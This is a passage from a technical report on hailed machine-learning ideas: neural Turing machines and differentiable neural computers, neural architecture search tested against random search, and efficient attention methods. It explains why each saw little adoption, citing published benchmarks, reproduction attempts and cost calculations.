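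In associative recall, the network was shown a list of items, then shown one of them again, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. The machine's error was close to zero after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM's had not fallen that low after a million. With a simple controller that had no memory of its own, the machine was also nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest it had trained on. In the sorting task, the network received 20 vectors with priorities and had to output the top 16 in order, and the machine again did much better than the LSTM. The gap was smaller on the other tasks. Both networks learned to repeat a sequence a given number of times, but only the machine could handle longer sequences than it had trained on, and it could not keep count beyond the number of repetitions in its training. When the task was to predict bits from a random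 source, the machine had only a small advantage.

Graves and colleagues also examined how the trained networks used memory. In the copying task, the machine wrote each vector to the next location, returned to the start and read the locations in the same order, much as a programmer would have done. So neural Turing machines pass the check that capsule networks failed, since the trained network did contain the mechanism that was supposed to explain its results. But the networks were tiny, and the simplest version of the copying machine had 17,162 parameters and 128 memory locations.

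### The differentiable neural computer

Two years later DeepMind published a successor, the differentiable neural computer (DNC), in *Nature*. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, listed three drawbacks of the first design. It could not stop blocks of stored data from overlapping, it could not free locations for reuse, and it lost track of the order of its writes whenever the write head jumped elsewhere. The DNC keeps the search by content but drops the shifts to neighbouring locations. A usage counter for each location shows which ones are free, and an N × N table of links records the order in which the network wrote to them.

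The main language test was bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of computer-generated question about very short stories, such as where the football is after John has picked it up in the playground. The set uses 156 different words. A single DNC trained on all 20 kinds had an average error of 3.8% and failed two of them, meaning its error on each was above 5%. The best earlier network trained on all 20 together had an average error of 7.5% and failed six.

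The DNC also trained on random graphs, which are networks of points joined by labelled lines, and then answered questions about real or invented graphs without further training. Given the connections between central London Underground stations, it followed a seven-step route to the right stations 98.8% of the time and found a four-step shortest route 55.3% of the time. Given a family tree, it inferred four-step relations, such as "maternal great uncle", with 81.8% accuracy. The best LSTM reached only 37% on the first and easiest lesson in route-following. In a puzzle about moving blocks, Graves and colleagues could read the DNC's first move from its memory with 89% accuracy well before it made the move, so it seemed to be storing a plan.

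Both machines got press coverage. ARN, an Australian trade publication, wrote that the 2014 system could mimic some of the brain's memory skills and "even program like a human". Durusau (2014), in *Google's Secretive DeepMind Startup Unveils a "Neural Turing Machine"*, relayed another report that compared it to human short-term memory. Science News headlined its story on the DNC *AI system learns like a human, stores info like a computer* (2016). A Guardian report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Creates AI Program That Uses Reasoning To Navigate the London Tube*, hinted that something more sophisticated might one day replace assistants such as Apple's Siri. In DeepMind's more restrained announcement, *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) hoped that the DNC would be a new tool for computer science and a new metaphor for neuroscience. Press reports are weaker evidence of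 acclaim than an independent researcher's verdict, but together with publication in Nature they are probably enough to count the idea as hailed.

### Training runs that failed

DeepMind never released code for the 2014 machine, so other programmers had to work from the paper. Collier and Beel found seven public attempts (*Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, 2018). In three of them, the programmers reported that training sometimes failed because the gradients became "NaN" (not a number), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. Others reported slow learning or didn't say how fast their versions learned.

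Collier and Beel blamed details missing from the original paper, in particular what the memory should contain before the first step. Five of the seven attempts filled it with random numbers. Collier and Beel tried the same in ten runs per task, and the typical run did not learn to copy in the time allowed. When they filled every location with the same tiny value, 0.000001, the machine learned all three tasks they tried, about as fast as the original paper had reported. It learned to copy four to five times faster than an LSTM.

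This is good evidence that the neural Turing machine was trainable, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. Of the three attempts with NaN gradients, only one used random starting values, and one used a small constant, the method Collier and Beel recommend. Their version also limited the size of the controller's outputs and of the gradients, which may have helped as much as the constant starting values. Their learning curves show the median of ten runs, which would look fine even if three or four runs had gone badly.

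Specialists had noticed problems with training earlier. In *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) of IBM reported that the machine often learned well with a small memory, "although not always", and they tried reorganising the memory to make learning more reliable. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, attributed the difficulty to depth. Training involves tracing each error back through every step of the sequence, so a long sequence behaves like a network with very many layers. Even so, Aleš's machine accurately copied sequences six times longer than those in training.

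DeepMind did release code for the DNC, but the DNC's training was erratic too. The 3.8% error on bAbI came from the best single network. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (Franke, Niehues and Waibel, 2018) compares that figure with the same Nature paper's average over runs that began from different random values. The average error was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the average run failed 11 of the 20 kinds of question. A typical DNC therefore had a higher error than the earlier network it was supposed to have beaten, whose 7.5% may also have come from a favourable run.

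Franke and colleagues then trained their own DNCs and measured how much the memory contributed to each answer. It contributed a lot in the networks that learned the task properly and almost nothing in the others, where the controller produced the answers alone. They suspect the cause is a direct connection from the controller to the output. Early in training the memory returns mostly noise, so the quickest way to reduce the error is to bypass it, and a network that bypasses its memory never learns to store anything useful there.

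### Repairs

Franke and colleagues tackled this by randomly cutting parts of the direct connection during training, which forced the network to rely on its memory. They also rescaled the signals inside the network to keep them in a steady range and removed the table of links, because the DNC hardly used it on these questions. The average error fell to 6.3%. A version with a second controller that read the text backwards reached 3.2%, and its results varied much less from run to run.

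Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*, looked for faults in the memory itself and found three. Their copy of the DNC had an average error of 16.9%, so outsiders could reproduce the average result, if not the best one.

The most serious was in the search by content. A location often holds both a label to search for and the data that goes with it, but cosine similarity compares the key with both. Suppose the first two numbers in each location are the label and the last two are data. One location holds (1, 0, 2, 2), another holds (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and the controller searches for the label (1, 0) with the key (1, 0, 0, 0). The first location has exactly the right label, but its similarity is only 0.33 because its data make the vector longer. The second has the wrong label but scores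 0.71. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the numbers it isn't searching for, which raises the first location's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 0.71.

The DNC had two other faults. When it freed a memory location, it reset the usage counter but left the old contents in place, where later searches could still find them. Each write also added a little noise to the table of links, so a chain of reads became more blurred at every link. Csordás and Schmidhuber wiped the freed locations and sharpened the links. Masking and wiping together reduced the average error on bAbI to 9.5%. With wiping and sharpening, the network solved without error a long version of the repeated copying task that the original DNC could not solve at all.

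The repairs worked, but nearly all the evidence comes from artificial tasks. Franke and colleagues also tried theirs on real text, a set of about 380,000 questions about CNN news articles. Their two networks answered 69.0% and 69.8% correctly. The six specialised models in their table that used attention over the article, with no memory to write to, scored between 63.0% and 77.9%. Four of the six did better than the best memory network, three of them by less than five points. The comparison is a little unfair to the repaired DNC, because Franke and colleagues had not tuned it for the task.

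### Why attention made the write operation unnecessary

A neural Turing machine has to work through its input in order. The weights at step 500 depend on the memory and the weights at step 499, so a chip can't calculate them until step 499 is done, however many operations it can run at once. An LSTM has the same limitation, but adding an external memory makes training slower and takes up more computer memory. In tests by Franke and colleagues, a DNC took four times as long as an LSTM to train on each example and needed more than twice as much computer memory. Much of the increase came from the table of links, because its size grows with the square of the number of locations. Graves and colleagues had already offered a less demanding approximation in 2016, since they had used at most 512 locations and expected real tasks to need thousands or millions.

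The transformer, introduced in 2017, avoids the problem. It keeps a separate record of every position in its input, and at each position it searches all the records available there. During training it can do this for all positions at once, so a transformer with 50 layers goes through 50 stages in sequence, whether the text has a hundred words or ten thousand.

The saving is not in the amount of arithmetic. If a neural Turing machine has one location for each of T positions, its T steps take roughly T² · M multiplications, and attention over vectors of the same size takes about as many. The difference is that the transformer can do them in parallel. (Its cost for long inputs is a problem of its own, and the efficient-attention methods tried to solve it.)

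The transformer is probably easier to train for another reason. A neural Turing machine gets no benefit from reading its memory until it has learned to write, and no signal about what to write until it has learned to read. A transformer automatically stores something for every position, so it has to learn what to store but not where to put it or when to erase it. It doesn't have to manage free locations, and what it stores doesn't leak into neighbouring ones.

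### Whether the idea came back

Someone could object that the neural Turing machine did not fail, because attention is the same as its content search. The formulas are close, since both compare a key with everything stored, turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and return a weighted average. The transformer uses a different measure of similarity. It also stores separate vectors for searching and for returning, which happens to avoid the main fault that Csordás and Schmidhuber found in the DNC.

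But the search by content was not new in 2014. Graves and colleagues named earlier work on attention as a precursor, including a translation system published the month before. The transformer's inventors, who were also working mainly on translation, could have got the idea from that work. The resemblance isn't enough under the rule that an earlier idea gets credit only for a specific mechanism that later developers trace to it. The neural Turing machine added writing, erasing and moving between locations to content search, and the transformer has none of these.

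A better case for the objection is that trainable memory has returned since 2024, in three designs that work quite differently:

| Design | How it finds stored content | What it changes while in use |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing machine (DeepMind, 2014) | similarity to a key, then shifts to neighbours | erases and adds at each step |
| Transformer attention (Google, 2017) | similarity to a key | adds a record for each new position |
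| Memory layers (Meta, 2024) | similarity to trained keys, using only the best few matches | nothing |
| Titans (Google, 2024) | passes a query through a small network | adjusts that network's weights |
| Engram (DeepSeek, 2026) | looks up the exact last few pieces of text | nothing |

Memory layers and Engram give a model a large store of facts that it can look up with little computation. Training fills the store, and afterwards the model only reads from it. Like neural Turing machines, they aim to separate memory from computation, but they hardly count as neural Turing machines because they can't write to the store after training.

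Titans comes closer, since it stores new information while it reads, but it has no numbered locations. Its memory is a small neural network, and it stores information by briefly training that network, with larger adjustments when the input is surprising. Titans therefore shares the goal of the 2014 work but doesn't use its mechanism of shifting, sharpening, erasing and adding. If a developer used Titans in a frontier model, that would be a success for Titans rather than for neural Turing machines. The same holds for Engram, whose developers train large models themselves and could easily build it into one.

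No frontier model with a published design is known to use a neural Turing machine or a DNC. Twelve years after publication, the idea counts as a false positive, though closed laboratories may use methods that outsiders can't see.

### Reliable training and simpler rivals

Unreliable training is a useful warning because it can show up early. The DNC's average error, not just its best result, was available as soon as the Nature paper came out. For a new method, it makes sense to ask for the average and spread of results over many random starts, and whether an independent group has matched them.

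But the answer can mislead in both directions. Collier and Beel's work suggests that a bad result may come from a detail the inventors left out, and a regulator who relied on the seven public attempts would have underestimated the machine. A method can also become reliable and still go unused. By 2019 researchers had corrected the worst training problems of both machines, but no frontier developer is known to have adopted either one.

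So it probably mattered more that a simpler method did the same job. Researchers can make part of that comparison from the start by removing pieces of the new method and measuring what is lost. When Franke and colleagues removed the DNC's table of links and changed nothing else, the average error on bAbI rose from 16.7% to 17.6%. The rest of the comparison depends on what other researchers invent. Nobody could have compared the DNC with a transformer in October 2016, because the transformer paper came out eight months later.

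## Neural architecture search and the test of random search

A simple alternative to neural architecture search is to pick network designs at random. Anyone could have compared the two in 2016, but the comparison that changed many researchers' minds was not published until 2019.

A neural network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Engineers usually choose an architecture through experience and trial. In neural architecture search, an algorithm makes the choice, but people still have to define the search space, which is the set of architectures the algorithm may propose.

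### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016) of Google Brain, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design another. The controller was a small LSTM with two layers of 35 units that generated a design as a series of choices, each depending on the earlier ones. For every convolutional layer, it selected the height and width of the pattern detectors (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). That makes 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network has 64^15, or about 10^27, possible designs, not counting the choice of which layers to connect.

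A program then built the proposed network, trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The cube of that accuracy became the controller's reward. Ordinary training can't trace an error back through a choice such as "5 pixels or 7", so Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. After each batch of m designs, they adjusted the controller's parameters in the direction

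(1/m) · Σ_k Σ_t ∇ log P(a_t | earlier choices) · (R_k − b)

Here a_t is the t-th choice in design k, P is the probability the controller gave it, R_k is the design's reward, and b is a running average of earlier accuracies. If two networks reach 94% and 90%, their rewards are 0.83 and 0.73. With b at 0.78, the bracket is positive for the first design and negative for the second, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat the first design's choices and less likely to repeat the second's.

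The image search went through 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). The best design had an error of 4.47% on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then widened every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best human design of a similar kind had an error of 3.74%, and a more refined one had 3.46%. Zoph and Le had also decided where the pooling layers went, so the algorithm did only part of the designing.

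Their other test was Penn Treebank, a small collection of text on which researchers compared language models by perplexity, where lower is better. The search produced a replacement for the LSTM unit, and a model using it reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0.

Neural architecture search was clearly hailed as a breakthrough. In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the work at the company's developer conference under the name AutoML. He hoped that within three to five years it would let hundreds of thousands of developers design networks for their own needs, a skill he said only a few people with PhDs then had. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) recalls "substantial media attention". Even critics such as Yang, Esperança and Carlucci wrote, in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), that the field promised to be as much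 of a "game-changer" as convolutional networks had been in 2012.

### Making the search cheaper

The first architecture search for image networks used more than 10,000 GPU-days, though sources disagree on whether it took two weeks or up to four. Most of that computation was wasted, because the program trained each network only to measure its accuracy and then discarded the trained parameters.

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, introduced ENAS, which reuses trained weights across designs. It treats every design as a path through one large network, and designs that include the same operation share that operation's weights. The search alternates between training these weights and training the controller, which proposes designs. While the controller is fixed, the program trains the shared weights on designs sampled from it. The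 program then fixes the weights and trains the controller to propose designs that do well on held-out data. At the end, the program samples several designs, keeps the best and trains it again from scratch.

Sharing weights saves computation, but *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no single design can reach its best performance with weights it shares with the others. If the best design needs unusual weights, the search may pass it over.

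Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dropped the controller. Their method searches for a cell, a small block of layers that the final network repeats many times. At each connection in the cell, DARTS runs all candidate operations at once and mixes their outputs:

mixed output = Σ_o [ exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′) ] · o(x)

Three operations with scores α of 1, 0 and 0 get shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Since the shares change smoothly, ordinary gradient-based training can improve them. The weights w have to fit the training data, while the scores have to do well on held-out data:

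minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

Solving this exactly would mean fully training the network after every small change in α. DARTS instead takes a single training step, uses the result as a stand-in for w*, and then updates α. When the search stops, it keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the chosen network from scratch.

| Method | Reported cost of the search | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
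|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le (2016) | 800 GPUs for two to four weeks (images) | 3.65% | 62.4 |
| ENAS (2018) | 1 GPU for less than 16 hours | 2.89% | 55.8 |
| DARTS (2018) | 5 GPU-days for images, 2 for text | 2.76% | 55.7 |

The table makes the later searches look better than they were. ENAS reached an error of 2.89% with CutOut, a training trick that hides a random patch of each image, and 3.54% without it. A human design trained with CutOut had already reached 2.56%, although with more than five times as many parameters.

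### Li and Talwalkar's test

To test whether ENAS's results came from the search or the search space, Pham and colleagues drew a text design at random. It got a perplexity of 81.2, far worse than the 55.8 ENAS achieved. Two random image cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS. But each test compares the best design from a long search with a single random draw. Liu and colleagues tried 8 random designs for text and 24 for images, which is still very few.

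Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search more compute. They drew random designs from the DARTS search space and trained each for one pass through the data. The best quarter continued to four passes, the best quarter of those to sixteen, and so on up to 300. Stopping weak designs early let them try more than 300 designs for text and more than 700 for images with about as much compute as DARTS used. They also tested a version of random search that used weight sharing, as ENAS does, but had no controller. It trained the shared weights on random designs, used them to score thousands of other random designs, and picked the best.

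| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Few random designs (Liu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, re-run by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, re-run by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% (best run 2.85%) |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% (best run 2.71%) |

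(The ENAS perplexity of 56.3 is the one Li and Talwalkar cite. A copy of the ENAS paper gives 55.8.)

Li and Talwalkar concluded that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both tests, which is a little generous to random search. On text, random search was 0.1 behind the published ENAS figure and beat only the re-run. On images, it won only if its best run of ten is compared with the single figure reported for ENAS. It also used nine GPU-days on images, while Pham and colleagues reported half a day for their ENAS search, although the re-run of ENAS needed six days in all.

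DARTS beat random search with early stopping on both tests. Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on text, but a second attempt with different random starts had a worse perplexity of 56.5, so the win may have been luck. The experiment showed that the gap between an elaborate search and a random one was far smaller than the earlier baselines had suggested. A human-designed LSTM variant in the same comparison had a perplexity of 54.4, better than anything the searches found.

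Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Their own experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars, much less than the 2016 search.

### How the training recipe and the search space did the work

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish random search, which tries many designs and keeps the best, from random sampling, which draws only one. Random sampling is much easier to beat, because on average it does only as well as the average design.

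Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight designs found by the search and eight random designs from the same search space, using the same training recipe. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse on average than the random ones. Only one method, a variant of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, which most of the methods had been tuned on, the largest improvement was 0.69 percentage points.

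The training recipe mattered more than the search method. Yang and colleagues took eight random designs from the DARTS search space and trained them first plainly, then with tricks common in recent papers, such as hiding patches of images, distorting images automatically, training for longer and widening the layers. The tricks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points. The best of these random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result. A paper that combined a new search method with a better recipe could therefore report a record even if the search contributed little.

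The search space is the other part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The designs averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the worst reached 96.18%. The people who built the space had already put in most of what makes an image network good, including how cells stack and the shortcuts between them. When Yang and colleagues replaced the operations in the cell with deliberately clumsier ones, the accuracies shifted by only 0.18 points.

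A small calculation shows what this leaves for a search to do. It compares the DARTS space with an invented, less carefully built one, whose designs average 85% with a standard deviation of 4. If accuracies in both follow a bell curve, the best of n random designs should on average reach:

| Designs tried | DARTS space | Invented wide space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 97.4% | 91.2% |
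| 100 | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Trying a hundred designs gains ten points in the wide space but only about half a point in the DARTS space, where one random draw beats the best of a hundred from the wide space. (The bell curve slightly overestimates the best accuracy in the DARTS space, since the best of the 214 real networks reached 97.56%.) A clever algorithm might find the same design in fewer tries, but it could raise accuracy very little in the DARTS space.

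Random variation between training runs can also hide a difference this small. Yang and colleagues trained each of 32 designs twice from different random starts, and a design's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. The rankings from the two rounds of training had a correlation of only 0.48, so a good part of any ranking of designs in this space is noise.

In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) went beyond the usual search spaces by using random-graph formulas to connect the parts of a network. Three networks from one formula classified 79.0% to 79.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard human design that uses a similar amount of computation. Networks from the same formula performed almost alike, but performance differed clearly between formulas. Xie and colleagues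 stressed that their networks still reflected human assumptions, because a person had designed the process that generated them.

In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, Biderman and Scheirer (2020) concluded from these studies that architecture search "by and large does not work". They also reported that more than 75% of the papers citing Xie and colleagues did so as evidence that architecture search was effective. Their complaint about baselines is fair, but their conclusion is too broad, because DARTS slightly outperformed random search with early stopping and the tests covered few search spaces.

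Random search leaves more room for improvement in other search spaces. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used NAS-Bench-101, a table of about 423,000 small image networks that researchers had already trained, so the best possible result is known. Random search over 2,000 of these networks reached an average accuracy of 93.66%, compared with a best possible 94.18%. A perfect search would have removed about 8% of the remaining errors. The 2023 survey adds that random search does poorly in large and varied spaces, as the invented example suggests.

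### What searches found

The strongest argument for architecture search is the networks it has produced. In *EfficientNet* (2019), Tan and Le used a search to find a small image network that balanced accuracy against the number of calculations. They then enlarged it by a fixed rule that increased depth, width and image size together. The largest version classified 84.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly with 8.4 times fewer parameters than the best earlier convolutional network. It is uncertain how much of this came from the search, because people devised the enlarging rule, which also improved older networks designed by hand. In 2021 another Google team retrained the older ResNet design with modern training methods and a different scaling rule. The resulting networks were about as accurate as EfficientNet and ran faster on Google's chips.

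Search was probably most useful on phones, though this report doesn't count gains confined to them. A network's speed on a particular phone is hard to guess from its design, so an algorithm that measures it has an advantage over an engineer. In 2019 Google used such a search for MobileNetV3, which was faster and more accurate than its human-designed predecessor.

Two much smaller finds did reach large language models. Both are activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies to the output of its units. The common choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In 2017 Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched automatically through combinations of basic operations and settled on Swish, whose simplest form is

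Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, multiplies the output of Swish by a second signal computed from the same input:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(x · W) × (x · V)

Swish is weak evidence for the value of search, though. Other researchers had already proposed the same formula by hand, and Lindauer and Hutter credit it to one of those groups. Researchers added the multiplication in SwiGLU themselves, and in the 2020 experiments that introduced it, a version with a different smooth function did about as well. The Swish formula is also so short that a program could have found it by trying every combination of that length.

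Squared ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and squares the rest, has a clearer origin. In 2021, So and colleagues at Google searched through variations of the transformer's program and found a design called Primer, which had squared ReLU as one of its two main changes. Nvidia later used the function in its Nemotron-4 models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters. Attempts to adopt a whole design found by search went less well. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an earlier search, showed no clear advantage in the shared test by Narang and colleagues.

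Architecture search did deliver by the adoption rule, since developers of large models trace specific components to it. But the measured gain is small, and it came years after the acclaim of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.17 for SwiGLU as a whole, and only part of that can come from Swish.

### Trained models and AI agents as designers

Researchers still work on the older methods, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) builds on DARTS. The more consequential recent work starts from language models, in two ways.

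One way is to search for changes to an already trained model. Nvidia's Puzzle method (2024) builds alternatives to each layer that need less computation or memory, trains each to imitate the original layer, and then calculates which combination loses the least accuracy within set limits on speed and memory. Applied to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, it produced a 51-billion-parameter model that Nvidia says generated text about twice as fast and kept more than 98% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Nvidia then used the method on the 405-billion-parameter Llama to make Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which it released openly in 2025. Another Nvidia project, Jet-Nemotron (2025), searches for the layers of a trained model that don't need full attention. These searches avoid training each candidate from scratch, which took most of the computation in 2016, because the candidates inherit most of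 what the original model learned. But the savings are mainly in running a model, and people designed and trained the original.

The other way is to let a language model propose the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to rewrite a piece of code, runs automatic tests on the result, and feeds the best versions back for further rewriting. Google reported that it sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. A frontier model therefore uses AlphaEvolve's output, but that output is a faster program for an existing design, and the figures are Google's own. DeepMind's researchers also ran a test similar to Li and Talwalkar's. On two mathematical tasks, they had the language model repeatedly rewrite the original program without building on earlier successes, and it did worse than the full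 method. They did not publish the same comparison for neural network design.

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) made the boldest claim. It reported that a system of AI agents, working without human help, had discovered 106 new forms of linear attention that beat existing ones. Linear attention is a substitute for the transformer's usual attention that needs less compute. The agents wrote, trained and analysed the designs in 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours. All the experiments used small models, with at most a few hundred million parameters. No independent group seems to have confirmed the gains at large scale, and no frontier developer is known to have adopted any of the 106 designs.

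The 2019 conclusion still holds for the methods and search spaces that Li and Talwalkar and Yang and colleagues tested, but it is weak evidence about AI agents. The 2016 controller had 70 units and began each search untrained. A language model has been trained on much of the published research on network design, can write operations outside a predefined list, and is not confined to the narrow search spaces that left earlier algorithms little to find. The random search test can be adapted for such agents by having a second copy of the same language model propose equally many designs without seeing any results. Every design from both copies would be trained with the same recipe. If the agent's best design was no better than the best of these blind proposals, its performance would be due to the model's prior knowledge and the number of tries.

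## Efficient attention and the effect of longer inputs

The 106 designs that AI agents reported in 2025 were all forms of linear attention, one approach in a long effort to make the transformer's attention more efficient. Researchers published many such methods in 2020. Two of them, Reformer and Performer, earned oral presentations at ICLR, a leading conference that gave these slots to about 2% of submissions. Hardly any leading model used the new methods for several years. Since 2025, however, several of the strongest open-weight models have used some form of efficient attention, mostly because inputs have become much longer.

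### The cost of full attention

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

o_i = Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d_h) · v_j ÷ Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d_h)

where d_h is the number of entries in a query. Tokens whose keys match the query get the most weight. An input of n tokens has n² pairs of query and key, so doubling the input quadruples this part of the work.

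How much that matters depends on the rest of the layer. Take one token in a standard layer of width d, meaning that each token's vector has d numbers, and count the multiplications. Producing the query, key, value and final output takes four d × d matrices, or 4d² multiplications. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, widens the vector to 4d numbers and shrinks it back, for another 8d². Comparing the query with n keys takes n · d, and averaging n values takes n · d again. Therefore

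cost of attention ÷ cost of the rest = 2nd / 12d² = n / (6d).

This ratio also limits how much compute any efficient attention method can save. If attention took no compute, the layer's total compute would fall by a fraction equal to the ratio divided by one plus the ratio.

| Example | Input length n | Width d | Attention relative to the rest | Saving if attention were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
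| BERT (2018) | 512 | 768 | 0.11 | 10% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2,048 | 12,288 | 0.03 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 128,000 | 7,168 | 3.0 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,000,000 | 7,168 | 23 | 96% |

The ratio is only a guide to the order of magnitude. The last two rows apply the formula to the models' length and width as if their layers were standard. The formula assumes that the attention heads, which run side by side on shorter vectors, add up to width d, and that every token draws on all n tokens. In a model that writes text, each token draws only on the tokens up to that point. This halves the ratio averaged over a whole input, from 23 to about 12 in the last row, though the ratio for the millionth token is still 23. The formula also leaves out the time a chip spends moving data. Real designs differ from the standard layer too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads of 512 numbers each, which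 add up to nine times its width, and it uses a mixture of experts instead of the standard feed-forward network.

Long inputs also take up memory. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. A common design stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers, for a total of 4,096 bytes. In a model with 61 layers, a million tokens would fill 250 gigabytes, about three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics chip.

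### Five kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is to fix in advance which tokens each token can draw on. In Longformer, which Beltagy, Peters and Cohan published in 2020, token i attends only to

S(i) = { j : |i − j| ≤ w/2 } ∪ G,

a window of w neighbours plus a few global tokens G that connect to everything. The number of comparisons then grows with n · w instead of n². Information from outside the window can still arrive, but only by relay through several layers or through a global token. BigBird, which Google published the same year, adds a few randomly chosen tokens to each set, so that a short chain of links joins any two tokens.

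Reformer (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) selects tokens by content. Most of the weight in full attention tends to fall on the keys most similar to the query, so it may be enough to find those. Reformer sorts vectors into buckets with the hash function

h(x) = position of the largest entry in [xR, −xR],

where R is a random matrix. Vectors that point in similar directions usually land in the same bucket, and tokens attend mainly within their own bucket. Similar vectors sometimes land apart, so Reformer can repeat the sorting with several random matrices, at extra cost.

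Facebook's Linformer (2020) shortens the list of keys and values. Its inventors observed that the table of attention weights is close to low-rank, meaning that a much smaller table holds nearly all the same information. Write Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values. Two learned matrices E and F, each of size k × n, mix the n keys and values down to k:

output = softmax( Q · (E K)ᵀ / √d_h ) · (F V)

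With n = 4,096 and k = 256, each query requires one-sixteenth as many comparisons. But E and F set a maximum input length. They also mix later tokens with earlier ones, so the method can't be used in models that generate one token at a time.

Performer (Choromanski and colleagues, 2020) changes the order of the calculation. It replaces exp(q · k) with a product φ(q) · φ(k) of two separately transformed vectors, so that

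o_i = φ(q_i) · [ Σ_j φ(k_j) v_jᵀ ] ÷ ( φ(q_i) · Σ_j φ(k_j) )

The sums over j are the same for every query, so a program can compute them once, and the amount of computation grows with n instead of n². In a model that generates text, the sums become running totals. Performer builds φ from random numbers chosen so that φ(q) · φ(k) equals exp(q · k) on average. Other forms of linear attention use the same reordering with a different φ.

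Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) came later and drops attention altogether. For each input channel it keeps a small memory h, which it updates at every token:

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t · x_t,  y_t = c_t · h_t

The network computes a_t, b_t and c_t from the current token, so it can learn to retain a name and discard filler words. An LSTM works similarly, but Mamba's update is linear in h, which lets a chip process many steps in parallel during training.

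Performer and Mamba compress everything they have read into a memory of constant size. This lets them generate text with little compute, but that memory can't hold every detail of an input that keeps growing. The limit is a handicap when they have to repeat an exact phrase from much earlier in the input.

### Why the early methods gave so little

At the input lengths of 2020, even eliminating the quadratic part of attention would have saved only 10% of the arithmetic in BERT and 3% in GPT-3. GPT-3 was the main early exception to using full attention in every layer. It alternated full layers with layers that used a sparse, banded pattern, though by the same calculation these can't have saved much arithmetic.

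Most of the approximations also lost some accuracy. In *Long Range Arena* (2020), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google compared ten efficient designs with the ordinary transformer on inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tasks included classifying film reviews character by character and pictures pixel by pixel. The ordinary transformer scored 54.4 on average. BigBird scored 55.0, Longformer 53.5, Performer and Linformer 51.4 each, and Reformer 50.7. On inputs of 4,000 tokens, Performer ran almost six times as fast as the ordinary transformer, while Reformer ran slower.

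These scores came from small models trained from scratch on each task, and the ranking changed easily. S4, a model related to Mamba, later scored above 80. In 2023, Amos, Berant and Gupta showed that the ordinary transformer nearly matched it if first trained on the task's own data without labels. So the benchmark was weak evidence either way about large pretrained models.

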